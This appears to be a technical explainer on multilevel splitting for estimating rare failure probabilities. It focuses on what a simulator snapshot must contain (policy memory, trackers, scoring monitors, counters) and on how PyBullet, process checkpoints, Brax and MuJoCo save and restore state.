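# Simulator state cloning, restarts and determinism in multilevel splitting

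## How multilevel splitting works and what it asks of a simulator

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of a rare event. The analyst runs many simulated episodes, stops and saves those that get partway to the event, and continues each one several times from that point with fresh random numbers. Repeating this at a series of thresholds turns one very small probability into a product of moderate ones, each of which can be measured well with a modest number of runs. The method began in nuclear physics and has since spread to telecommunication networks, chemistry and, most recently, tests of AI agents, where the rare event is a failure such as a collision in a driving simulator.

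Splitting needs a simulator that can stop partway through an episode, save its state, and resume from that state more than once, whereas an ordinary simulation study only needs one that runs episodes from start to finish. The estimate is correct only if each resumed copy has the same probabilities of future outcomes as the original episode had at that point.

### Why counting failures is not enough

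Crude Monte Carlo estimates a failure probability p by running M independent episodes from start to finish and reporting the fraction that fail. On average this fraction equals p. Its relative error, meaning its standard deviation divided by p, is √((1 − p)/(Mp)). Achieving a relative error of ε therefore takes about (1 − p)/(ε²p) episodes, as Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset set out in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* (2014).

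Estimating a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% takes about 10⁸ episodes of plain Monte Carlo simulation. A count of rare events fluctuates by about its square root, so a 10% error requires about 100 observed failures, and failures occur on average once per million episodes. At one second per episode, the job would take a single machine more than three years. Stopping after a million episodes would not help much, since about 37% of such studies would contain no failures.

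Nearly all of this effort goes into episodes that never came close to failing. One remedy, importance sampling, changes the simulator's probabilities so that failures become common, then corrects the estimate for the change. Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (1999), warn that a badly chosen change can do worse than crude simulation, and that finding a good one generally takes at least a rough mathematical analysis of the rare event, which may not exist for a complicated simulator. Splitting leaves the simulator's probabilities unchanged and instead shifts effort to the episodes that look more likely to fail.

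### From a score to a product

Splitting starts with a score, a number that the program computes during an episode and that rises as failure approaches. In a driving simulator it might measure how small the gap to the nearest pedestrian has become. The analyst then picks levels, which are increasing thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₘ of the score, with the last one standing for failure itself. If every episode must pass all the levels on its way to failure, the failure probability factors as

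p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

where p₁ is the probability of reaching L₁ before the episode ends harmlessly, and each later pₖ is the probability of reaching Lₖ given that the episode has reached Lₖ₋₁.

The first stage estimates p₁ by ordinary simulation, as the fraction of N episodes that reach L₁. When an episode first reaches L₁, the program also saves a snapshot, a stored record from which the episode can resume. In the second stage, the program restores these snapshots and runs N continuations from them, each with its own random numbers, until each continuation reaches L₂ or ends. Restoring one snapshot several times is called branching. The fraction of continuations that reach L₂ estimates p₂, and snapshots saved at L₂ are the starting points for the third stage. The procedure repeats up to Lₘ, and the product of the m fractions estimates p. *A Comparison of RESTART Implementations* (Garvels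 and Kroese, 1998) describes the result as a tree, with the first episodes as roots and a path producing offspring whenever it reaches the next level.

Episodes reach L₁ in different conditions, with one car already braking and another still accelerating. Starting the second stage from the whole collection of snapshots preserves the proportions in which these conditions arose. An analyst who restarted every second-stage run from one typical near miss would measure a probability other than p₂.

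The idea goes back to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project, according to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020). Kahn and Harris described it in print in 1951, for particles passing through matter. In their scheme, a particle that enters a more important region splits in two, and each half carries half the weight and is "treated independently from then on", as quoted by Glasserman and colleagues. A. J. Bayes applied the idea to queues in 1970. Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano rediscovered it in 1991 for telecommunication traffic and named their version RESTART, for Repetitive Simulation Trials After Reaching Thresholds. A path in RESTART splits every time it crosses a threshold, whereas the procedure above splits it only at the first crossing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying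 the risk of AI agents that act over many steps, places its estimates from intermediate states in this line of work.

### Fixed splitting, fixed effort and adaptive levels

In fixed splitting, every episode that reaches a level produces the same number of copies. The estimate is the number of failures at the end divided by the number there would have been if every copy had reached the next level. Choosing the number of copies is difficult because the analyst seldom knows beforehand how likely a copy is to reach the next level. If that chance is 0.1, ten copies per crossing keep the population steady on average. With eight copies at each of five successive splits, the expected population falls to about a third of its starting size, and with fifteen it grows almost eightfold. Glasserman and colleagues prove, for a class of models, that the best choice is about 1/p copies per crossing, where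 p is the chance of reaching the next level.

Fixed effort avoids the problem by setting the number of continuations per stage and dividing them among the available snapshots. Garvels and Kroese found it more accurate than fixed splitting for the same budget and less sensitive to where the levels are placed. It needs somewhat more memory. They also showed that dividing the continuations evenly among the snapshots always gives a smaller variance than drawing a random snapshot for each continuation.

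Both versions need levels chosen in advance. *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* (Cérou and Guyader, 2007) instead sets them during the simulation. In the form that later papers analyse, the program runs n episodes to their end and records each one's highest score. The k-th lowest of these scores becomes the next level. The program discards the K episodes that never rose above this level and replaces each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. The copy follows the survivor until it first rises above the level, then continues with fresh random numbers. Each round multiplies the estimate by the surviving fraction, (n − K)/n. The rounds stop once the level passes a final threshold, and the last factor is the fraction of the current episodes that failed.

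An adaptive run sets its level only after the episodes have finished, which is too late to save a single snapshot at the crossing. The program must instead store a snapshot each time an episode reaches a new highest score, or have some other way to return to that moment.

Any of these versions can end in extinction, when no episode lies above the next level, leaving none to copy. With fixed levels, this happens when every continuation falls short. In the adaptive version, it happens when all current episodes share the same highest score, which is possible because a copy that starts at its parent's peak and never climbs further ties with the parent. An extinct run gives an estimate of zero, which must be included when averaging over runs. Suppose there are six levels, each with probability 0.1, and only 20 independent continuations per level. More than half of all runs would go extinct, and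 the others would overestimate the probability by just enough, on average, to compensate. Rerunning the extinct ones until they succeeded would therefore more than double the average estimate.

### A one-in-a-million failure

Take p = 10⁻⁶ again, with six levels of probability 0.1 each and N continuations per level. If the runs within and across stages are independent, the formula of Garvels and Kroese gives the relative variance of the estimate as approximately the sum of (1 − pₖ)/(pₖN) over the levels:

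6 × 0.9/(0.1 × N) = 54/N.

A 10% relative error means a relative variance of 0.01, so N = 5,400. All six levels together take 32,400 partial episodes, about 3,000 times fewer than the 100 million full episodes that crude Monte Carlo needs. A partial episode may be shorter or longer than a full one, but no plausible difference in length would offset a factor of 3,000.

The exact number of levels matters little. Garvels and Kroese recommend levels with probabilities near e⁻², about 0.135, which here means seven levels and about 30,400 partial episodes. For the adaptive version that discards one episode at a time, the formula of Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset gives about 20,500 partial episodes, not counting the work of sorting the scores.

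All these figures assume that the program can draw independent episodes from the exact distribution of episodes above each level, so that every run in a stage is a separate trial with the same chance of success. In practice, several runs start from one snapshot, and some snapshots are more dangerous than others. Suppose half the snapshots at a level have a 0.19 chance of reaching the next one and the other half have a 0.01 chance, for an average of 0.1. With ten continuations per snapshot, by Garvels and Kroese's two-stage formula, the variance of the fraction of runs that succeed in that stage is 81% higher than it would be for independent runs with the same 0.1 chance. The ten runs from one dangerous snapshot tend to succeed together, so they carry less information than ten runs from ten snapshots.

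*On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Delyon and colleagues, 2018) gives the corresponding result for the adaptive version outside the ideal case. When the process has continuous paths and the number of episodes is large, the variance is the ideal value plus a term that measures how much the chance of eventual success differs among the states in which episodes enter each level. The 5,400 is therefore a lower bound for this choice of levels, and a score that ranks states badly will raise the actual number.

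### When the estimate is right on average

An unequal mix of snapshots widens the spread of the estimate without changing its average. Suppose an episode that has reached some level has a chance h of going on to fail. Ten copies, each with a tenth of its weight, together contribute 10 × (1/10) × h = h on average, the same as the original would have. Splitting therefore leaves the expected total unchanged at every level, wherever the analyst places the levels.

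The adaptive version is harder to justify, since its levels depend on the same episodes that it then copies. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, proved that its estimate still has expected value exactly p, for any score, any number of episodes and any k. Their theorem needs several assumptions:

- Given an episode up to its first crossing of a level, the rest of it must follow the same probability law from which the program draws the continuations of its copies. In the paper's main setting this follows from the Markov property, which says that the past affects the future only through the present state.
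- The law of the continuations must vary with the level in a suitably continuous way (right-continuity). Copying up to the first moment strictly above the level secures this.
- The choice of levels, the numbers of copies and the decision to stop may depend only on what the episodes did up to the current level. Giving extra copies to the episodes that later turned out to fail would break this condition.
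- The procedure must end after finitely many rounds, with either a fixed upper limit on their number or weights that always sum to one.

The second of these is easy to get wrong in code. Bréhier and colleagues tested two slightly faulty programs on a particle that drifts towards one barrier and only rarely reaches the opposite one, with a true probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. One program discarded exactly k episodes per round even when more of them tied at the level, and its average estimate was 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 86 times too low. The other also allowed copies to start from states exactly at the level, and its estimate was about half the true value. The correct program gave consistent estimates across all the settings they tried. They chose a coarse time step to make ties frequent, but ties would also be routine with a score that takes only a few distinct values, such as a count of completed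 steps.

An estimator that is correct on average can still mislead when the number of runs is small. In another of their tests, a particle could reach its target by two routes, and the score was its horizontal position. The average estimate over six million runs of the whole algorithm was 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but without the 1,000 largest values it was 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹. Most of the probability lay on a route that this score almost never led the copies to take, so a rare run that did take it returned an enormous value. Someone with a few hundred runs would probably have seen a stable estimate with a narrow confidence interval that was much too small. They recommend repeating the estimate with different scores and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap, which is a fair test because the correct answer does not depend on the score.

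### Three demands on the simulator

The theorem assumes that the simulator can resume an episode from the middle. A black box, meaning a simulator that runs only from start to finish, cannot do this and requires other methods. For a simulator that can resume, the assumptions reduce to three requirements.

A snapshot must hold the full state, meaning enough information that knowing anything earlier would not change the probabilities of what follows. If the save function omits part of that state, the omitted part is called hidden state, and the continuations belong to a different episode from the one being saved. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), which resumes language-model agents midway through a task, likewise explicitly assumes that the state of the agent's environment "can be reconstructed exactly".

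Copies must also continue under the same probabilities that would have governed the original episode from that point on. A simulator that briefly switches off its sensor noise after each restore breaks this requirement, even if the snapshot is complete. The error then enters at every level and compounds when the conditional probabilities are multiplied. If each of six conditional probabilities is estimated 20% too high, the estimate of p is about three times its true value.

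Finally, copies must be independent of one another given the state they start from. In the theorem, each continuation uses random numbers independent of everything drawn before. The simple argument from weights does not need this, because an average of ten copies has the same expected value whether or not they resemble each other. The proof for adaptive levels and every variance figure above do rely on it. If ten copies share a seed, the number that fixes the whole sequence of a pseudorandom generator, they all repeat the same continuation and amount to one continuation counted ten times.

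Splitting does not in itself require a reproducible simulator, meaning one in which the same start, seed and actions always give the same trajectory, bit for bit. The theorem concerns only the distribution of what follows a saved state. A physics engine whose rounding errors vary from run to run can still support splitting, as long as that variation affects copies and original episodes alike and counts as part of the randomness under study. Reproducibility becomes necessary when an analyst has no snapshot and must rerun the episode from its start to get back to the crossing.

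## What counts as the full state of an episode

In symbols, a snapshot S holds the full state of an episode at time t if

P(future | S and everything before t) = P(future | S).

This is the Markov property, which Cérou and colleagues assume in their proofs. A simulator's saved state may not have this property, because the save function writes out only the variables its programmers chose.

### Deciding what belongs in the state

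López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, use splitting to estimate how often a wireless network fails to recover from a disruption. They write one step of a simulator as

X(t + Δ) = Sim(X(t), W(t)),

where X is the state and W is randomness drawn for that step, independently of the past. The equation suggests a practical test for any value that the program reads during a step. A snapshot can omit the value if it is a constant, if the program can recompute it from other saved values, or if the program draws it afresh at every step. Anything else belongs in X.

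According to López and Azarbahram, the vast majority of simulators used in communication network studies can resume from a saved state with fresh randomness. Tests of agents are harder to resume because the policy, the tracker and the scoring program are often separate from the simulator, each with its own memory, and the simulator's save function does not save that memory.

More than one record can serve as the full state of an episode. The complete history, including every random draw, is always enough, but it is wasteful to store, and a much smaller record can also work. Suppose a repair takes between 0 and 10 hours, with every duration equally likely, and is still under way after 8 hours. A simulator typically draws the duration when the repair begins and then counts down, so the obvious snapshot stores the countdown. The snapshot could instead store only the 8 elapsed hours and let each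 copy draw its own remaining time, uniformly between 0 and 2 hours. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) builds a splitting method on this kind of redrawing, which lets copies of one episode explore different timings. The redraw must account for the elapsed time, because a copy that drew a new duration between 0 and 10 hours would have a different probability distribution over its future.

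The score can leave out parts of the state that the snapshot has to keep. In one of Dengler and colleagues' examples, a system fails only if its two power sources fail in a set order. On the shortest route to failure, one source fails twice, each time almost as early as possible, and the other lasts almost as long as it can. A score based only on which sources are working gives the same value to an episode on this route and to one that cannot follow it. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) reports that existing splitting techniques fail on such models because the discrete part of the state does not reliably measure the distance to failure. Such a score only wastes runs, though perhaps so many that the method becomes useless. If the snapshot omits the timers, however, the estimate converges to the wrong number.

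### Observations, logs and physics variables

Three kinds of record can be mistaken for the full state but usually omit part of it. One is an observation, which is what the policy receives at one step. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) points out that the observations in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, leave out joint and object velocities, the button logic and the controller's target pose. A single camera image can look the same whether a block is at rest or sliding.

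A log holds what someone wanted to analyse later, which may not be enough to resume the episode. *WhatIf* (2026), a system for simulating crowds of language-model agents, stores two records after every round. The first has the agents' positions, decisions and messages, which is enough for a recap. The second adds their prompt histories, targets, exposure counters and tracking tables, and the system uses it to resume a live run or fork a new one.

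A perfect save of the physics engine's variables can also leave out part of the episode's state. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of simulated robot benchmarks, notes that the success checks in RoboTwin use the commanded gripper opening. Two episodes with identical bodies in identical positions can therefore receive different verdicts if their commanded openings differ.

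The agent's history is also part of the state. In *EgoVine* (2026), by Cheng, Lyu and colleagues, a language model plans household tasks in a symbolic world with deterministic rules. Two paths can reach the same physical state even though the planner has seen different things on each. *EgoVine* therefore restores the planner's visible context and number of remaining steps along with the world. It lets two paths share a sampled continuation only if their visible history, goal, policy, remaining steps and decoding constraints all match.

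Ordinary text generation is a rare case in which the log is the full state. With a fixed model, prompt and sampling rule, the next word's probabilities depend only on the prompt and the text so far. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) can therefore shift sampling effort among partial responses without saving any other state.

### What an agent test adds to the physics

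If the policy is a recurrent neural network, the episode's state includes the vector of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next, which summarises what it has received so far. If the program restores the simulator but resets this vector to zero, the policy resumes as though the episode had just begun. If the program leaves the vector unchanged, the policy resumes with the memory of whichever episode ran last. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, by Kapturowski and colleagues, studies a related problem in training, where stored memory goes stale because the network's parameters have changed since it was saved. In a test with fixed parameters, saving the vector is enough to preserve the policy's memory.

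Many robot policies have memory even without a recurrent network, because they choose a batch of actions and then carry them out one by one. *CALVIN-MAX* saves the queued actions along with the policy's histories and its buffers of robot states. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) branches robot episodes to find out whether a failure alarm is worth acting on. It saves only between batches, when the queue is empty, which is every 8 or 10 steps depending on the policy. In splitting, an episode may cross a level in the middle of a batch, so the analyst must either save the queue or check for crossings only between batches.

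A driving system usually contains a tracker, which estimates where other vehicles are and how fast they are moving from all the detections so far. Its planner may also keep data between steps, such as a search tree or the previous plan, as a starting point for the next search (a warm start). A warm start can change the plan as well as speed up the search, because a solver for a difficult planning problem may settle on different solutions from different starting points. A copy of the episode without this data might therefore brake where the original would have steered.

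Wrappers are small programs that sit between the policy and the simulator, where they reshape observations and enforce the rules of the test. One common wrapper stacks the last few frames so that the policy can perceive motion, and a copy of the episode's state must include those frames too. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which trains policies by branching from saved states, restores a cached observation, the record of lost lives in Atari games, and the elapsed-step counters.

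Even one counter can change the results substantially. Episodes in *RESCUE* end after 220 steps, and a copy made at step t normally gets the remaining 220 − t. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried instead giving each copy as many new steps as the median successful episode takes. For one policy, this changed the classification of 29 of 55 failed episodes. They ran this comparison before correcting an error in some of their branches, so the exact count is unreliable, but the step counter clearly affected the outcome.

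Other agents also have state. A simulated driver may have decided to change lanes but not yet moved. If a car is scripted to cut in at 0.6 seconds, the clock is part of the state. For language-model agents, the state includes the conversation and the condition of their tools, so *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the complete execution state rather than the dialogue alone. The full state also includes cached contact forces in a physics solver and the state of the random number generators.

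A snapshot must include the state of the monitor that computes the score. This is easy to forget because the monitor doesn't influence the agent, but it determines when an episode has crossed a level and whether it has failed. CALVIN's task checker, for example, compares the current scene with a reference recorded at the start of each instruction. In a trial reported in *CALVIN-MAX*, someone moved an object 12 cm, and the checker reported a push that had never happened because it was using the old reference. After the reference was updated, it reported nothing while the robot held still for 30 steps. López and Azarbahram also let the score depend on added variables for temporal context, such as the time left before a recovery deadline, and the snapshot must include these too.

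How much of the full state a snapshot needs depends on what will continue from it. *SimPT* (2026) lists the simulator's state, the active stages of the task and the step number as the contents of its snapshots, but no policy memory. After a failure, a scripted expert takes over from the restored scene, so the failed policy's memory doesn't affect what follows. The same snapshots would be incomplete for splitting if that policy had any memory, because in splitting the policy itself must continue as it would have from that point.

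### A fault that the snapshot omits

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that in 1% of episodes a sensor has a latched fault, one that stays on for the whole episode once it has occurred, and that it is present from the start. There is one level before failure. Episodes with the fault reach the level with probability 0.5 and then fail with probability 0.2. Healthy episodes reach it with probability 0.05 and then fail with probability 0.001. The true failure probability is

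0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻³.

Faulty episodes make up 1% of all episodes but supply about 9.2% of the snapshots at the level. An episode reaches the level with probability 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0545, and faulty episodes contribute 0.005 of that. The snapshots from faulty episodes lead to about 95% of all failures.

Now suppose that the fault is hidden state. The first stage is unaffected and still gives 0.0545. The second stage depends on what happens to the fault when the program restores a snapshot:

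| Effect of restoring on the fault | Failure probability after the level | Estimate converges to | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it as it was | 0.0193 | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | correct |
| Clears it | 0.001 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 19 times too low |
| Redraws it with its original 1% chance | 0.0030 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 times too low |
| Redraws it with the 9.2% chance that holds at the level | 0.0193 | 1.05 × 10⁻³ | correct |
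| Switches it on | 0.2 | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 10 times too high |

Redrawing with the original 1% chance is wrong because 1% is the frequency for new episodes, and an episode that has reached the level is no longer new, just as a repair already 8 hours old is no longer new. Redrawing with the 9.2% chance is sound, for the reason Dengler and colleagues give for their timers. With ten copies per snapshot, it also cuts the variance of the second-stage fraction by a factor of about 2.6, because the copies of one snapshot no longer share the same fault. In practice, however, an analyst seldom knows the 9.2%, and the right chance also depends on everything else in the snapshot. If faulty cars tend to reach the level faster, the chance should be higher for a snapshot of a fast car than for one of a slow car.

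Running more episodes narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce the error. Suppose restoring clears the fault. With 10,000 independent runs per stage, the 95% confidence interval is typically about 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.9 × 10⁻⁵. With a million runs per stage, it narrows to about 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.8 × 10⁻⁵. The true value lies far above both intervals.

Moving the level is also an unreliable check, even though a correct program gives the same average wherever the levels are. If every episode reached the level immediately, clearing the fault there would give 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is close enough to 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ to look like confirmation.

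The direction of the error depends on whether the restored value is safer or more dangerous than the values episodes typically have when they reach the level. Clearing a fault makes the copies safer, so the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high when the snapshot loses something protective, such as the armed state of an emergency brake or a tracker's correct estimate of a pedestrian's speed. Redrawing the value from its original distribution can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a fault slows a car so much that it seldom reaches the level, but also leaves it unable to swerve if it does. Cars with this fault are then rarer among the snapshots than among new episodes, so redrawing gives the fault to too many copies.

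### Checking a snapshot for omissions

One way to check a snapshot is to restore it several times and see whether the results agree. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) does this for a benchmark of language-model agents, restoring five clones of each snapshot and comparing their digests, which are short fingerprints computed from the data. All 144 checks passed, and the comparison also caught all 45 deliberate changes, such as an incremented counter or a dropped message. However, the paper notes that a sensitivity check within the snapshot cannot detect state that the snapshot omits. For example, if the snapshot omits a latched fault, all five clones will lack it and their digests can still match.

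It is better to compare a restored copy with the continuation of the original episode. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved checkpoints with fixed seeds, and every one reproduced the recorded motion of the robot's joints exactly. They then switched off the random disturbances and required each restored copy to repeat what its parent had done. This stricter test revealed a mismatch in the observations in the part of the benchmark that adds sensor noise. They corrected the program and reran the affected branches. In the corrected experiments, a copy keeps its parent's particular sensor corruption, which is a real counterpart of the latched fault.

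Where randomness cannot be switched off, the analyst can compare failure frequencies instead. The program runs ordinary episodes, saves and restores each one when it first reaches the level, and continues it once. If the snapshot is complete, these interrupted episodes fail as often as uninterrupted ones. In the latched-fault example, 10,000 uninterrupted episodes would contain about ten failures, while 10,000 interrupted ones would usually contain one or none. For a much rarer failure, the analyst can compare the probability of reaching an intermediate level, but this cannot detect hidden state that matters only later in the episode.

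### Splitting a complete driving system

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) applies adaptive splitting to a simulated car with most of these forms of memory. The car has 4 seconds, in 40 steps, to get past a stationary obstacle on a motorway while one vehicle cuts into the overtaking lane and another merges from the right. All the randomness comes from perception. At each step, a statistical model trained on 65,500 entries of real lidar data determines which vehicles the car fails to detect and how far off the other detections are. A tracker combines the detections. It keeps separate estimates for a vehicle that stays in its lane, moves left or moves right, and weights them by how well each fits. An optimising controller then plans the car's acceleration and steering.

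The failures were violations of four traffic rules based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Innes and Ramamoorthy wrote each rule as a formula in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Such a formula yields a number called its robustness, which is positive while the car obeys the rule and negative once it has broken it. Falling robustness therefore plays the part of a rising score. Each run of the algorithm began with 250 episodes and discarded the 25 safest at every stage. The comparisons were crude Monte Carlo with 250 episodes, importance sampling with a fixed change to the perception errors, and importance sampling that learned its change over ten stages of 250 episodes. Crude simulation with 100,000 episodes supplied the reference values. The table gives their results from five repetitions:

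| Method | Keep a safe distance | No unnecessary braking | Do not hold up traffic | Do not outpace traffic on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 1.2 × 10⁻² (± 4.0 × 10⁻³) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Importance sampling, fixed | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ (± 2.5 × 10⁻⁸) | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ (± 8.4 × 10⁻⁸) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ (± 3.9 × 10⁻⁸) | 0 |
| Importance sampling, learned | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ (± 2.1 × 10⁻⁵) | 7.6 × 10⁻²² (± 2.2 × 10⁻²¹) | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ (± 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁸) | 0 |
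| Adaptive splitting | 8.8 × 10⁻³ (± 6.2 × 10⁻³) | 1.5 × 10⁻³ (± 2.1 × 10⁻³) | 4.7 × 10⁻³ (± 3.4 × 10⁻³) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (± 1.8 × 10⁻³) |
| Reference | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

For the first three rules, splitting estimates were within about a third of the reference values, while both kinds of importance sampling were wrong by factors of a thousand or more. For the rarest rule, the splitting estimate was about seven times the reference value. That reference value comes from only about five violations, so it is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, but even the top of that range is only a third of the splitting estimate.

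Innes and Ramamoorthy do not define their ± figures. The figure for the rarest rule is too large to be the standard deviation of five estimates averaging 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, because that standard deviation could not exceed 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. If the other figures are standard deviations, splitting did much worse than the ideal case. Each stage keeps 90% of the episodes, so reaching a probability of 9.1 × 10⁻³ takes about 45 stages, and the ideal relative error is about 14%. The table gives 70%. Those stages also add about 1,100 partial episodes to the first 250. Crude Monte Carlo with the same total number of episodes would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 × 10⁻³, less than half the figure for splitting. The comparison with 250 crude episodes is therefore too favourable to splitting on this rule. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their method's varying number of simulations complicates comparisons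 of efficiency.

They also found the method sensitive to the number of episodes discarded per stage. They tried values from 2 to 225, and for the rarest rule both very low and very high values caused what they call unacceptable numbers of extinctions. These extinctions come from tied scores, which the scoring probably makes more common. Each rule must hold at all times, so an episode's score is its lowest robustness at any moment. Every episode starts from the same configuration, so all episodes that are least robust at the start have exactly the same score.

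The published algorithm is less clear about what a copy inherits. It copies the parent's trajectory and robustness values up to the crossing, then simulates onwards. The trajectory consists of the true positions, velocities and rotations of the vehicles and the actions of the car. The monitor's memory can be rebuilt from the trajectory because robustness depends only on the true states. This holds even for the safe-distance rule, which allows the car some time to fall back after another vehicle cuts in. The tracker's memory cannot be rebuilt this way because it depends on the noisy detections. The printed steps do not include copying the detections or the tracker's estimates, although the program may carry them over in some other way.

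If a copy did start with an empty tracker, the estimate could rise or fall. The new tracker would have little information about the speeds of other vehicles for the first few steps, which would tend to raise the estimate. It would also have lost any tracking error that had brought the car close to a violation, which would tend to lower the estimate, as clearing the latched fault does. For the rarest rule, the algorithm needs about 94 stages, and one episode in ten is a new copy at each stage, so a typical episode at the end would have passed through about nine restarts within its 40 steps.

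The results cannot establish whether the snapshot is complete, because with five repetitions and so wide a spread, an error of 50% or more could go undetected even on the first rule. Saving and restoring each episode once, without making extra copies, would be a much more sensitive test. If the snapshot is complete, about 91 (give or take ten) of 10,000 episodes interrupted this way should break the safe-distance rule.

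## Saving and restoring state in physics engines and games

Programs take snapshots in three main ways. They can call the physics engine's save function, copy the memory of the running program, or use a simulator whose entire state is an ordinary value that the program can store and reuse. The save function produces the smallest snapshots but leaves out the most, because it doesn't save the state of the software around the engine.

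### Save functions, memory copies and pure functions

PyBullet, the Python version of the Bullet physics engine, has typical save functions. `saveState` keeps a snapshot in memory, `saveBullet` writes one to disk, and `restoreState` restores either. Erwin Coumans, Bullet's developer, announced these functions in a forum thread, *Saving and restoring full state*. A user there soon found that restoring the physics did not change the environment's step counter, so after several restores the counter reached its maximum and the episode ended. Coumans advised resetting the counter in the Python code.

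The error depends on the step counter's value when the copies start. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and one of them reaches a level at step 400. If the counter is still near 1,000 from the previous run, the copies stop almost at once and few fail. If the program sets the counter to zero, each copy runs for up to 1,000 more steps instead of 600. If the chance of failure per step is small and constant, failure after the level is then about 1.7 times as likely as it should be.

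Copying the program's memory captures such counters without anyone having to list them. On Unix-like systems, the `fork` call duplicates a running process. The program pauses at the level and forks one child for each continuation. Parent and child share memory until one changes it, so a fork is fast and takes little extra space at first. The copy includes the policy, the tracker and the scoring program if they run in the same process, but not the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). Only the thread that called `fork` continues in the child, which can stall an engine that uses several threads. Parent and child also share open files and network connections, so they can interfere with each other.

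A process checkpoint writes a program's memory to disk so that it can resume later or on another machine. CRIU, a Linux tool, checkpoints a process together with its child processes. A virtual-machine snapshot stores a complete simulated computer, including its operating system, disk and programs. This suits a driving simulator that runs as a server with the driving software as a separate client, because both stop and resume together. Neither method saves the state of a policy on a remote server, and the real clock may have advanced by hours when the program is restored. Tests of software agents often use container snapshots, which are lighter than virtual machines.

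These methods need very different amounts of storage. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, each level has 5,400 continuations, and about 540 of them reach the next level and need a snapshot. Snapshots of 4 kilobytes each, enough for 500 engine variables, take about 2 megabytes per level. Process snapshots of 500 megabytes each take 270 gigabytes, and virtual machine snapshots of 4 gigabytes each take more than 2 terabytes. Storing only the memory that changed reduces the two larger totals by an amount that depends on the program.

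Old video games are an exception because the machines they ran on had very little memory. The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, so an emulator can save the console's complete state in a very small record. The emulator that AI researchers generally use lets the caller choose whether that record includes the emulator's random-number generator.

Brax, a physics engine from Google, and Waymax, a driving simulator from Waymo, treat the state as an ordinary value. Their central function has the form

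new state = step(state, action).

The step function is pure, meaning that it reads only its inputs and changes nothing except its output. Anything that carries over from one step to the next must therefore be part of the returned value. To take a snapshot, the program keeps that value. To branch, it calls the function again with the same value, or passes thousands of copies at once to a GPU. Brax keeps its step counter in this value, so restoring the state also restores the counter. The value doesn't include state kept outside the function, such as a recurrent policy's memory, so the program must store that as well.

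### MuJoCo's four layers of state

MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, keeps what changes during a simulation in one workspace, `mjData`, and the description of the robot and scene in another structure, `mjModel`. MuJoCo's *Simulation*, a chapter of its documentation, defines four layers of state, each of which contains the one before it:

| Layer | What it adds | What a snapshot of this layer still omits |
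|---|---|---|
| Physics | Positions, velocities, the internal states of actuators such as simulated muscles, and buffers of delayed controls and sensor readings | The clock and the memory of any plugins |
| Full physics | Time and plugin state | Current controls and applied forces, the poses of user-controlled bodies, and which optional constraints are switched on |
| Integration | Those inputs, the user's own data field, and the previous step's accelerations | The internal record of sleeping bodies |
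| Simulation | Everything in the workspace, including values that the engine could recompute | Changes to the model, and anything outside the engine |

The integration state is normally the right choice for splitting. It contains every input to the engine's calculation of the next step, so two workspaces with the same integration state produce identical results. Copying it is also much faster than copying the whole workspace, which MuJoCo makes large enough for the worst case. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, describes the state of its MuJoCo robots as positions and velocities only. This is close to the full state for a robot with simple motors and no delays, but it leaves out variables that affect the motion of a robot with simulated muscles or delayed controls.

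MuJoCo's integration state includes the previous step's accelerations because of how it calculates contact forces. At each step, an iterative solver computes the forces that stop bodies from passing through one another and keep joints together. It starts from the previous accelerations (a warm start), since the new solution is usually close to the old one. It stops when the answer is accurate enough, so the exact result depends on the starting point.

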